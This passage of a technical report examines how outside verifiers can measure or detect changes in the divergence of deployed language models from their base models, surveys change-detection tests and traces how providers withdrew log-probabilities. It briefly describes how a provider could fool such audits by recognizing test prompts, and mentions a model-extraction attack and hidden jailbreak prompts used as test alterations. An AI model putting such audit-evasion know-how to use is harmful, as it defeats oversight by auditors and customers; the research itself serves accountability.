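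Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, applied one method to many pairs of open models. They took 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. For each pair of models, they computed the log ratio for every passage, estimated the KL divergence as half the variance of the 10,000 ratios, and divided by the average passage length to get bits per byte.

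Half the variance of the log ratio approximates the divergence reasonably well when the two models are close. In the four-token example, it is 0.51 nats under the deployed model, and the true divergence is 0.61 nats. Both models score the same passages, so the method needs no samples from either. The table gives some of the results in bits per byte.

| Comparison | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
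| Copies of one small model with different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A fine-tuned model and its parent (66 pairs) | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| A model and its 8-bit version | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| A model and its 4-bit version | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Two random models of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The median divergence for fine-tuned models is less than half the median for random pairs of the same type, and more than three times the divergence between two copies of a model that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The fine-tuned pairs vary widely (standard deviation 3.6), so a few models moved much further than the median. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of the passages at about 0.71 bits per byte.

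The researchers found the 66 pairs through Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, where developers can record which model they started from. Going by the models' names, about 26 of the parents had already been fine-tuned. For example, the reinforcement-learning version of DeepSeek-Prover is listed with the supervised version as its parent, not the pretrained model. The median therefore probably understates how far finished models lie from their pretrained originals. It also pools supervised, preference and reinforcement learning, without a separate figure for each. After preference training, Amini and colleagues' GPT-2 review model had a directly measured divergence of 6.76 nats (9.8 bits) per continuation.

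These figures don't convert directly into an optimization budget, because a budget concerns the deployed model's own answers, not Pile passages. Training on conversations could change a model's replies to questions a lot and its predictions for encyclopedia text very little. Taking the variance also removes the average log ratio, so if a fine-tuned model gave every passage a log-probability exactly 50 nats lower than its parent did, the estimate would be zero.

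The estimate can also be far too high. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of half the passages by 20 nats and lowers that of the other half by 20. The average log ratio over any mixture of these passages is at most 20 nats, or 0.03 bits per byte, but the estimate, half the variance, is 200 nats, or 0.30 bits per byte. The median estimate of 0.40 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 nats per passage. The true divergence could be close to 0.40 if that spread comes from many small, independent differences between tokens, but it could be a tenth of that if fine-tuning just made some kinds of passage more likely and others less likely.

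Results for quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, offer tentative support for the second explanation. When Kishino and colleagues converted eight Llama 2 models to 8 bits, the log-probabilities of the same passages shifted in nearly the same way in every model, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the shifts (1 means the same pattern).

A rate per byte also does not show where in a text two models differ. If most of the divergence comes early, as in Cohen and colleagues' teacher experiment, a rate measured on long texts is too low for short answers.

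### Detecting a change from one token

A verifier who has measured a model's divergence also needs to know whether the provider has changed the model since. The verifier can check this by comparing the API's current outputs with its earlier ones, which requires neither the weights nor the base model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap version of this check for APIs that return top-k log-probabilities.

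The verifier sends the single letter "x" as a prompt, asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the tokens the API lists. One test uses ten such requests at an early date and ten at a later date. Identical requests return slightly different values, so the method compares averages. For each token that appears in any of the lists, the verifier computes the average log-probability at each date. If a response leaves a token out, the verifier uses the lowest log-probability in that response, since the missing token's can't be higher. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's two averages, averaged over all the tokens.

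The verifier then uses a permutation test to check whether the difference could be noise. It randomly splits the 20 responses into two groups of ten, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the split by date is equivalent to a random split. The p-value is the share of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as that of the split by date, and a low p-value indicates a change.

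Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on TinyChange, a set of 290 altered models they built by making 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants on chat data for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. In others, they deleted between about 0.1% and all of the weights, or added random noise to the weights. They also mixed their requests with random traffic to imitate a busy service.

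Two tests that use only text serve as baselines for the method. The first, from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The second compares a model's accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

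| Method | API output it uses | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the experiment does not establish that log-probability tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it clearly costs far less. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and appear to cover one request per prompt per hour. If so, a full test uses 20 hours of data, and running all 20 requests every hour would cost about $2.84 a year.

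Log-probability tracking is more accurate than the other methods on small changes. When weights were deleted from a model, it reached an AUC of 0.9 with 1 in 1,024 weights gone, the smallest fraction in the benchmark. The algebra questions reached that AUC only when 1 in 16 were gone, and model equality testing only when half were gone. Log-probability tracking also reliably detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, as a 33-token prompt raised the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x".

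All three methods did poorly on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. But weight distance is an imperfect guide to divergence. Kishino and colleagues found that late in pretraining, a model's weights keep drifting while the log-probabilities it gives to text barely change.

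### What live monitoring found

Log-probabilities from a live API are noisy even when nothing seems to have changed. Chauvin and colleagues queried GPT-4.1 with the prompt "x" for two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probability of each token fluctuated around a steady average. A verifier therefore can't conclude that a model has changed just because the log-probabilities in two responses differ in the third decimal place.

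The researchers then queried 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Because the researchers could not know when a model had really changed, they set a strict rule. They compared each window of 24 responses with the next and flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A statistic of 1.0 means the tokens' log-probabilities moved by one nat on average.

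Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are public. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine changes in a combined 4.1 years of monitoring. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years.

No provider has confirmed any of the 37 flagged changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change probably did not involve the model's weights. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer.

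The strict rule also makes the live monitoring less sensitive than the laboratory tests. A single fine-tuning step at TinyChange's very low learning rate would almost certainly shift the average log-probability by much less than one nat. The 37 detected changes are therefore large, and detecting none for OpenAI doesn't rule out small ones.

A provider could also defeat the method by recognizing the prompt and returning stored log-probabilities. Some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a provider might shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability of the token that ends an answer. A verifier could use longer and more varied prompts, but these would cost more.

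### Comparing samples of text

If an API returns only text, the verifier can use Gao and colleagues' test, which compares a sample of the API's responses with a sample from a reference, such as the published weights of the model that the provider claims to serve. The test scores how similar two responses to the same prompt are, and the most effective score they tried counts the positions at which both have the same token. If both samples come from the same model, a response from the API is on average as similar to a reference response as two reference responses are to each other.

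The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity within the first sample plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. Its expected value is zero when the models are identical. To judge whether an observed value is large, the verifier simulates the test many times with both samples taken from the reference.

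In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 openings from Wikipedia articles as prompts and collected ten 50-token continuations of each. They measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written). The test had much less power to tell a 16-bit model from its 32-bit original. Its power to detect fine-tuning exceeded 50% after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

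In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" applied its test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served Llama models. It counted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights as legitimate, and the test flagged 11 endpoints as different from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The reference can also be another API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three shadow APIs (unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models), using the official services as the reference. One shadow API gave significantly different outputs for the models it sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

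A dishonest provider might notice ten copies of the same prompt and answer them with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending 100 ordinary user questions once each. The verifier also generates 100 responses to each question with a local copy of the reference model. The reference model ranks all possible tokens at each position, and a response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The verifier then finds where the API response's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the API serves the reference model, its response is equally likely to fall at any position, so the positions for the 100 questions should be spread evenly. An uneven spread indicates a different model.

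Zhu and colleagues also considered providers who use an altered model for only some of the requests. They averaged the power over every share of requests sent to the altered model, from 0 to 100%, with 30-token responses and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table compares their test with Gao and colleagues' test under the same limit of 100 API responses.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
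| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B in 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B in 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt (three prompts) | 0.858–0.893 | 0.753–0.816 |

False alarms alone would produce a value of 0.05, so neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral with LoRA on 500 examples, and their test detected the change within the first pass through the data. Their learning rate was 100 times that of TinyChange, so TinyChange's weak LoRA results probably reflect very small updates rather than a general difficulty in detecting LoRA fine-tuning.

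One of their live results shows that a statistically significant difference can be trivial. The MMD test rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time, while the rank-based test rejected it less than 20% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each response. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to about 21%. A KL budget on the literal text would count the space too. If the base model leaves it out once in 1,000 responses and the deployed model always does, the difference adds about 10 bits of KL divergence per response. A developer who states a budget therefore has to specify how to treat formatting.

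### Prompts with two nearly tied tokens

Repeated sampling is expensive, and on most prompts a small change to the model seldom changes the first token at a temperature of zero. On some prompts, though, two tokens have almost equal logits, so rounding and noise make the API return sometimes one and sometimes the other. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses these prompts, called border inputs, to detect changes. A small change to the model breaks the near-tie, and the API starts returning the same token every time.

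Low temperature greatly magnifies a small change in logits. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, that token's probability rises from 50% to 99.995%. At a temperature of 1, it rises to only 50.25%, and the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the update is about 0.00001 nats.

To find border inputs, the verifier sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The researchers collected 50 reference samples for each of five such prompts. Each later check takes three samples per prompt and compares the answer frequencies with the reference. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. At that price, Gao and colleagues' test reached only 0.61, even at temperature zero, and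 it cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Among 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The search failed on two endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning, which contained the first token of the output. In a separate run, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

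### How many bits a detected change is worth

An optimization budget permits some divergence, but all these tests test the hypothesis that there is none. A developer well within a budget of 10 bits could still fail every one of them, because a deployed model normally differs from its base. Passing would not prove compliance either, because an unchanged API could have been over the budget from the start.

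A rejection does prove a minimum divergence, but the minimum is tiny. Suppose a test raises an alarm with probability β for the deployed model and α for the reference. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence over all the sampled responses together is at least

β · ln( β/α ) + (1 − β) · ln( (1 − β)/(1 − α) )

A test with 77.4% power and a 5% false-alarm rate guarantees a total divergence of at least 1.8 nats. Gao and colleagues' test used 250 responses, so the guaranteed minimum is about 0.01 bits per response. Even if the test never missed, the minimum would be only ln 20, or about 3 nats in total, which is 0.017 bits per response. The actual divergence could be thousands of times larger and produce the same alarm.

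The size of a test statistic can't substitute for a measurement of the divergence, because it also depends on the kind of change. Suppose an API lists 20 tokens, ten of which have a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, and an update makes those ten tokens ten times as likely. Their log-probabilities rise by 2.3 nats each, so the log-probability tracking statistic is about 1.16, but the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one is only 0.014 nats. Moving from the base to the deployed distribution in the four-token example gives a similar statistic, 1.04, but a divergence of 0.61 nats, 43 times as large. Both changes would exceed the threshold of 1.0 used in the live monitoring.

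When the MMD uses Gao and colleagues' similarity score, it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If one model outputs AA or BB, each half the time, and another outputs AB or BA, each half the time, the MMD between them is zero. The KL divergence between them is infinite, because neither model can produce the other's answers.

Gao and colleagues use the MMD to compare the sizes of divergences. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the published weights, about the same as the MMD between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This comparison does not give the divergence in bits. Across pairs of endpoints, the MMD only moderately predicted the difference in accuracy on a coding benchmark (R² = 0.39).

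A verifier could test whether the model has changed by more than a set tolerance, rather than whether it has changed at all. The verifier would choose a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and raise an alarm only if its rate had moved by more than five percentage points. This avoids false alarms over harmless updates, but a five-point change can correspond to very different amounts of divergence. A rise from 50% to 55% implies a divergence of at least 0.007 bits, while a rise from one in a million to 5% implies at least 0.71 bits, about 100 times as much. The tolerance would therefore have to depend on the base model's rate, which the verifier would need to measure or obtain from the developer.

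None of these five studies of change detection and equality testing calibrates its statistic against a known KL divergence. TinyChange orders its variants by the number of training steps, the fraction of weights deleted or the amount of noise. Zhu and colleagues vary the share of requests that the altered model answers, and Gao and colleagues compare their statistic with accuracy.

The existing results are also inconsistent, which calibration could resolve. At the median of 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit models, a 30-token response of about 120 bytes would carry about 53 bits of evidence, enough for an observer who knew both distributions to recognize the 8-bit model from a single response. Yet Zhu and colleagues' test could not distinguish 8-bit Gemma or Mistral from the originals with 100 responses. The test uses less information than the full log ratio, and the models answered chat prompts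 instead of scoring fixed passages, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that the bits-per-byte figures overstate the divergence in ordinary answers.

Researchers could do the calibration with open models and the public code for TinyChange. For each variant, they would use both sets of weights to compute its divergence from the original, run the restricted tests on the same pair, and record how the two results relate. The resulting curve would apply only to the kinds of change and the prompts in the experiment. A developer who wanted to hide a large divergence could choose a change the curve did not cover, such as a new response to one rare request.

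## What providers return today and what they have withdrawn

To use the plain Monte Carlo estimator, a verifier needs log-probabilities from the deployed model and access to a base model that will score submitted text. In mid-2023 OpenAI sold both. Since then, OpenAI and Google have withdrawn log-probabilities from their strongest models, and OpenAI has retired the base models it used to offer.

### OpenAI's completion models

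OpenAI had two text interfaces in 2023. The Completions API, which opened in June 2020, continued any text the user sent. The Chat Completions API, added in March 2023, took the messages of a conversation. At first only the Completions API returned log-probabilities. Willison (2023), in *LLM 0.11*, a release note for his command-line tool, called log-probabilities the most interesting feature of completion models and noted that each token came with up to five alternatives.

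By then OpenAI was already phasing out its older Completions API. In July 2023 it wrote in *GPT-4 API general availability* that chat accounted for 97% of its GPT API use and that retiring older completion models would free computing capacity. It had no plans to release new models publicly through the Completions API, but it promised log-probabilities for chat and delivered them by the end of the year.

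Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for text that users submitted to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It seems to have kept returning them for two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Plain Monte Carlo was therefore still possible in principle, but OpenAI didn't say which base model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from. Customers who fine-tuned davinci-002 themselves had both a base model and its fine-tuned version, and they could train new versions until October 2024.

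Logit bias changed next. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March 2024, after which the bias still influenced which token the model produced but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated it to 4 March and added that the API now listed the top 20 tokens instead of the top 5. Verifiers therefore lost an easy way to look up the log-probability of an unlisted token, but fewer tokens were unlisted.

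Users have reported other limits on the returned values that OpenAI has not confirmed. One user wrote in *Logit_bias not working as expected* that the values never included the effect of temperature and that the API returned no values when the model called a function. Another wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that OpenAI masked the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. If so, a verifier can't compute the log ratio for those tokens, which would make up 17.6% of sampled tokens in the small Qwen model that Nie and colleagues measured.

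OpenAI still offers the logit bias parameter, with a documented range of −100 to 100. But a user in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* reported that it worked in Chat Completions only when the request left both temperature and top-p unset. That would rule out binary search at temperature zero. The verifier could instead raise a rare token's logit until the token appeared about as often as the top token, then compare the two counts. With 1,000 draws split evenly between the two tokens, the estimated log ratio has a standard error of about 0.06 nats. This takes about 70 times as many queries as binary search, which needs 14.

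### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, but none of the company's reasoning models returned log-probabilities until GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A request for them to one of the GPT-5 models failed with the error that reasoning models did not support the feature.

Users can switch off reasoning in GPT-5.1 and its successors, and the API then returns some log-probabilities. In tests that users reported in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, all four models returned the log-probability of the sampled token. GPT-5.1 also returned lists of up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error for any list longer than one. A later test on GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

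These errors matter less to a verifier than they might seem to, because plain Monte Carlo uses only the sampled token's value. A user in the same thread suspected that OpenAI ignored the requested top-p on these models and always applied 0.98, which could matter more. If the API computes log-probabilities before applying that cutoff, the estimate is too low by at most −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats, at each token. Over 500 tokens, the error could reach 10 nats, which is larger than many plausible budgets.

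In the GPT-6 family, access to log-probabilities depends on a setting called reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request whose effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the restriction for Astra, released on 3 September 2026, but gives no reason. The entry for GPT-6.2, released on 17 November, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

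GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort unless a developer changes the setting. Even where reasoning effort can be set to "none", a verifier who does so to get log-probabilities is measuring a different system, whose divergence from the base model could be much smaller or larger than the default's.

Other features add processing that token probabilities would not reveal. The GPT-5.6 guidance in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a "pro" mode that does more work on a request and then returns a single final answer. OpenAI doesn't explain what the extra work is. If it includes choosing among several drafts, the log-probabilities of the chosen draft would not reflect the selection, as in the best-of-16 example. The deployed model also includes classifiers that, according to the same guidance, check GPT-5.6's output as the model writes it and may block some answers.

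The name in a request doesn't always identify one fixed model either. OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026. On 25 September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, without changing their names. It announced the fix and advised customers to rerun their evaluations.

### The end of OpenAI's base models

OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and davinci-002, citing declining use of older models. The same date applied to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. By 18 November, babbage-002 and davinci-002 were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. The original ada and babbage closed in January 2024, so OpenAI has now scheduled or completed the retirement of all five production models on which Carlini and colleagues tested their attack.

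OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which return log-probabilities without any reasoning setting, on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, and users who switch can still get log-probabilities by setting the reasoning effort to "none".

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing ones can't start training jobs after 6 January 2027. Researchers will then lose a way to calibrate the tests in the previous section on a production service, because a customer who fine-tunes a model knows which model it came from and can query both through the same API. Researchers can still run such experiments on open models, but they can't use them to measure how a commercial provider's noise, rounding and filters affect the result.

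Model retirement limits how long anyone can repeat a measurement. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but as little as two weeks for previews. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A verifier could ask for the same access, since an optimization budget is hard to check once the reference model is unavailable.

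### Google and the other providers

Google offers Gemini models through two services, the Gemini API and Vertex AI, its cloud platform. In October 2025, Gemini API users began getting an error that log-probabilities were not enabled for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several reported in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the same code had worked the day before, and none had seen an announcement. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned the values, and one user got them for Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. Another user, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, said it had been available on one service, then the other, then both.

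Switching services no longer helps with newer models. In 2026 J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither service returned log-probabilities for those models, and asked whether this was a fault or a decision. Someone, apparently Google staff, replied that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason and did not answer the question of whether the feature would come back.

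Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities through its public API. It used to let users write the opening of Claude's answer, which allowed prefix-conditional sampling, but ended this with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude models since then, a verifier mostly gets whole answers, and Anthropic often returns only a summary of the reasoning behind them.

Mistral's chat API also lacked log-probabilities in 2025, though it accepted a prefilled opening. xAI's API returned them, which is why Chauvin and colleagues could monitor it. DeepSeek returned up to 20 alternatives per token for its chat model and none for its reasoning model, but it showed the reasoning model's reasoning in full. DeepSeek also published the weights of both models and of the pretrained model behind them. A verifier with enough hardware can therefore measure how far the two models diverge from the pretrained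 model without using the API, although this measurement does not cover prompts or filters that a host adds.

The many companies that host open-weight models differ in whether they return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, about 23% of endpoints returned them in late 2025. The share of requests going to those endpoints could be much lower if a few heavily used closed models don't return log-probabilities.

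The next table shows the access each provider offered. Dates in the second column show when the description applied.

| Provider and models | Date | Log-probabilities | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Until January 2027 | Up to 20 per position | Temperature, logit bias |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 2025 | None | Hidden reasoning |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 2026 | With reasoning off, with some errors | Temperature accepted with reasoning off |
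| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | November 2026 | Only at effort "none" | Temperature only at effort "none" |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | November 2026 | None | No custom temperature; hidden reasoning |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | October 2025 | Through Vertex AI only | |
| Google Gemini 3.X | 2026 | None | |
| Anthropic Claude | 2026 | None | No prefilled answers from Opus 4.6 |
| Mistral chat models | 2025 | None | Prefilled answers; some open weights |
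| DeepSeek | 2025 | Chat model only | Full reasoning text; open weights, including a base model |
| xAI | 2025 | Yes | |

### The reasons providers have given

The dated changes follow, with the reason the provider gave for each.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the end of its older completion models | Computing capacity and a focus on chat |
| Around September 2023 | OpenAI ends scoring of submitted text on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | None known |
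| March 2024 | OpenAI stops logit bias from changing returned log-probabilities | Followed the disclosure of a model-extraction attack |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview without log-probabilities | None known |
| October 2025 | Google removes log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 from one of its services | None given |
| 2026 | Google returns no log-probabilities for Gemini 3.X | "Working as intended" |
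| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra without log-probabilities or custom temperature | None given |
| September 2026 | Scheduled end of OpenAI's last two base models | Declining use |

Users disagreed about why OpenAI changed the API in March 2024. One connected the change to a November 2023 paper on extracting training data from ChatGPT, but another pointed out that the paper had come out more than three months earlier. Carlini and colleagues say OpenAI changed the API after they reported their attack, which fits the dates better.

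Preventing model extraction is a good reason for that change, but a weaker one for withholding log-probabilities altogether. The attack used logit bias to read every token's logit. Without logit bias, each response lists at most 20 values. If the model's hidden vector has 4,096 numbers, each new prompt adds 4,096 unknowns and only 20 equations, so collecting more prompts never determines the output layer. The slower binary-search attack reads only the tokens that the model produces, so removing log-probabilities doesn't stop it. Restricting logit bias therefore does more to block extraction.

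Competition is another motive. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the model's reasoning text, but it did not apply that reason to log-probabilities.

Reasoning models give providers a technical reason for caution, although neither OpenAI nor Google has offered it publicly. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning leads to "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and that once the reasoning is complete, the model assigns 99% probability to the next token. The API would report 99% for whichever answer appeared. A developer could easily misread that as the model's confidence in the answer, even though a second request would give the opposite answer almost half the time. The figure would still be useful to someone who understood what it measured.

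### The case for keeping log-probabilities

Developers use log-probabilities to decide when to trust an answer. The developer who started the thread on GPT-5 had used them to rate answers drawn from retrieved documents, and lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Repeated sampling can replace log-probabilities but costs more. In the 60% example, 1,000 requests would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. Ten requests would cost ten times as much as one and would be enough to show that the model's answer often varies.

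Where an API returns no log-probabilities to track, auditors can use the border-input method on some models. It is also cheap and needs only text, but it requires a temperature near zero and a visible first token. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and hides its reasoning, so auditors can use neither log-probability tracking nor the border-input method on it. They can still compare samples of text, but this detects small changes much less reliably.

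Morris and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues all relied on features that a provider later changed or withdrew, so other researchers can't repeat their work on the same service. Researchers can still test the methods on open models, but they can't use those models to check findings about a particular commercial system, such as the amount of noise in its log-probabilities.

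Finlayson and colleagues argue that the ability to detect a changed model is a benefit of an API rather than a flaw, because customers can then hold the provider to account and have better grounds to trust it. A provider could publish a changelog instead, and OpenAI's entry on the image fault shows that this can be useful. But a changelog contains only what the provider chooses to report, and Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes at companies that confirmed none of them.

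### Whether withholding probabilities prevents distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Probabilities make this more efficient because they give the likelihood of every listed alternative. Sampled text carries the same information with more noise.

Suppose a student model starts with the base distribution in the four-token example and learns from the deployed model. Standard training changes each token's logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. With full probabilities, this difference for D is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. With a single sampled token, it is 0.875 if the deployed model produced D and −0.125 otherwise. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is still 0.375. Withholding the probabilities therefore leaves the average direction of training unchanged but adds noise, which the distiller can reduce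 by using more text.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1, which made them much better at mathematics. DeepSeek owned R1 and could have used its probabilities, but it trained the smaller models on text alone. The samples included the full reasoning, which suggests that hiding reasoning protects a provider more than hiding log-probabilities does.

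In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models. If the accusation is right, they collected the exchanges through an API that returned no log-probabilities. Anthropic's evidence came from its own records, so outsiders can't easily check the scale.

Withdrawing scoring access blocks on-policy distillation, an efficient method in which the student writes the text and the teacher assigns probabilities to it, so the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. This is impossible if the API returns probabilities only for the teacher's own output. Other distillation methods still work but are less efficient.

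A verifier loses more than a distiller. The student uses the same weights for every prompt, so noise in individual tokens averages out over millions of positions, and the student only has to become useful. A verifier has to estimate a number accurately for a particular deployed model on stated prompts. In the earlier entropy example, token counts from half a million draws still left an error of about 25 nats on a single answer.

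## What access an outside verifier of an optimization budget would need

No public API for the strongest closed models both returns log-probabilities and scores text under the base model. To check an optimization budget for one of these models, a verifier has to negotiate access with the developer, and how much access the verifier needs depends on the claim being checked.

### The weakest access for each claim

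| Claim | Weakest access that supports it | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The model has changed | Text-only access at two dates | The provider does not recognize the test prompts, and the settings are the same at both dates |
| The divergence is at least x | Text from the deployed model and scoring access to the base model | The developer has supplied the true base model |
| The divergence is about x | The same, plus the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens | The log-probabilities describe the system that wrote the text, and the prompts come from the stated set |
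| The divergence is at most x | The same as for "about x" | Also, outputs too rare to appear in the sample do not have extreme log ratios |
| No output became more than c times as likely | Inspection of a system built to enforce the cap | The inspected system is the one that serves users |

A verifier can detect that a model has changed without access to the base model, and needs very few tokens if the API returns log-probabilities. One log-probability test by Chauvin and colleagues uses 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens, while the text-only test by Gao and colleagues uses about 29,000 and 20,000.

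A verifier can prove a divergence of a few bits with samples from both models. If the deployed model's answers are almost completely predictable, the verifier can get an upper bound from that model's text and the base model's scores for it.

Sampling can't confirm a cap on the maximum probability ratio, but a developer can build a system that can't exceed one. The simplest system draws 16 answers from the base model and shows the best. An answer can appear only if the base model drew it at least once, and the probability of that is at most 16 times its base probability. A fine-tuned model needs a more complex decoder that runs the base model alongside it and tracks the log ratio of the answer so far. At each position, the decoder limits every token's probability to what the remaining allowance permits. If the allowance runs out, the decoder samples from the base model. This requires running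 two models, but the verifier then has to check a program rather than search 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers.

### What a full check requires

To show that a developer has kept within an optimization budget, a verifier first needs the log-probabilities of tokens sampled from the deployed model and scoring access to the base model, which are the two inputs to plain Monte Carlo. Scoring access to the deployed model is optional and helps with rare outputs that the verifier can name in advance.

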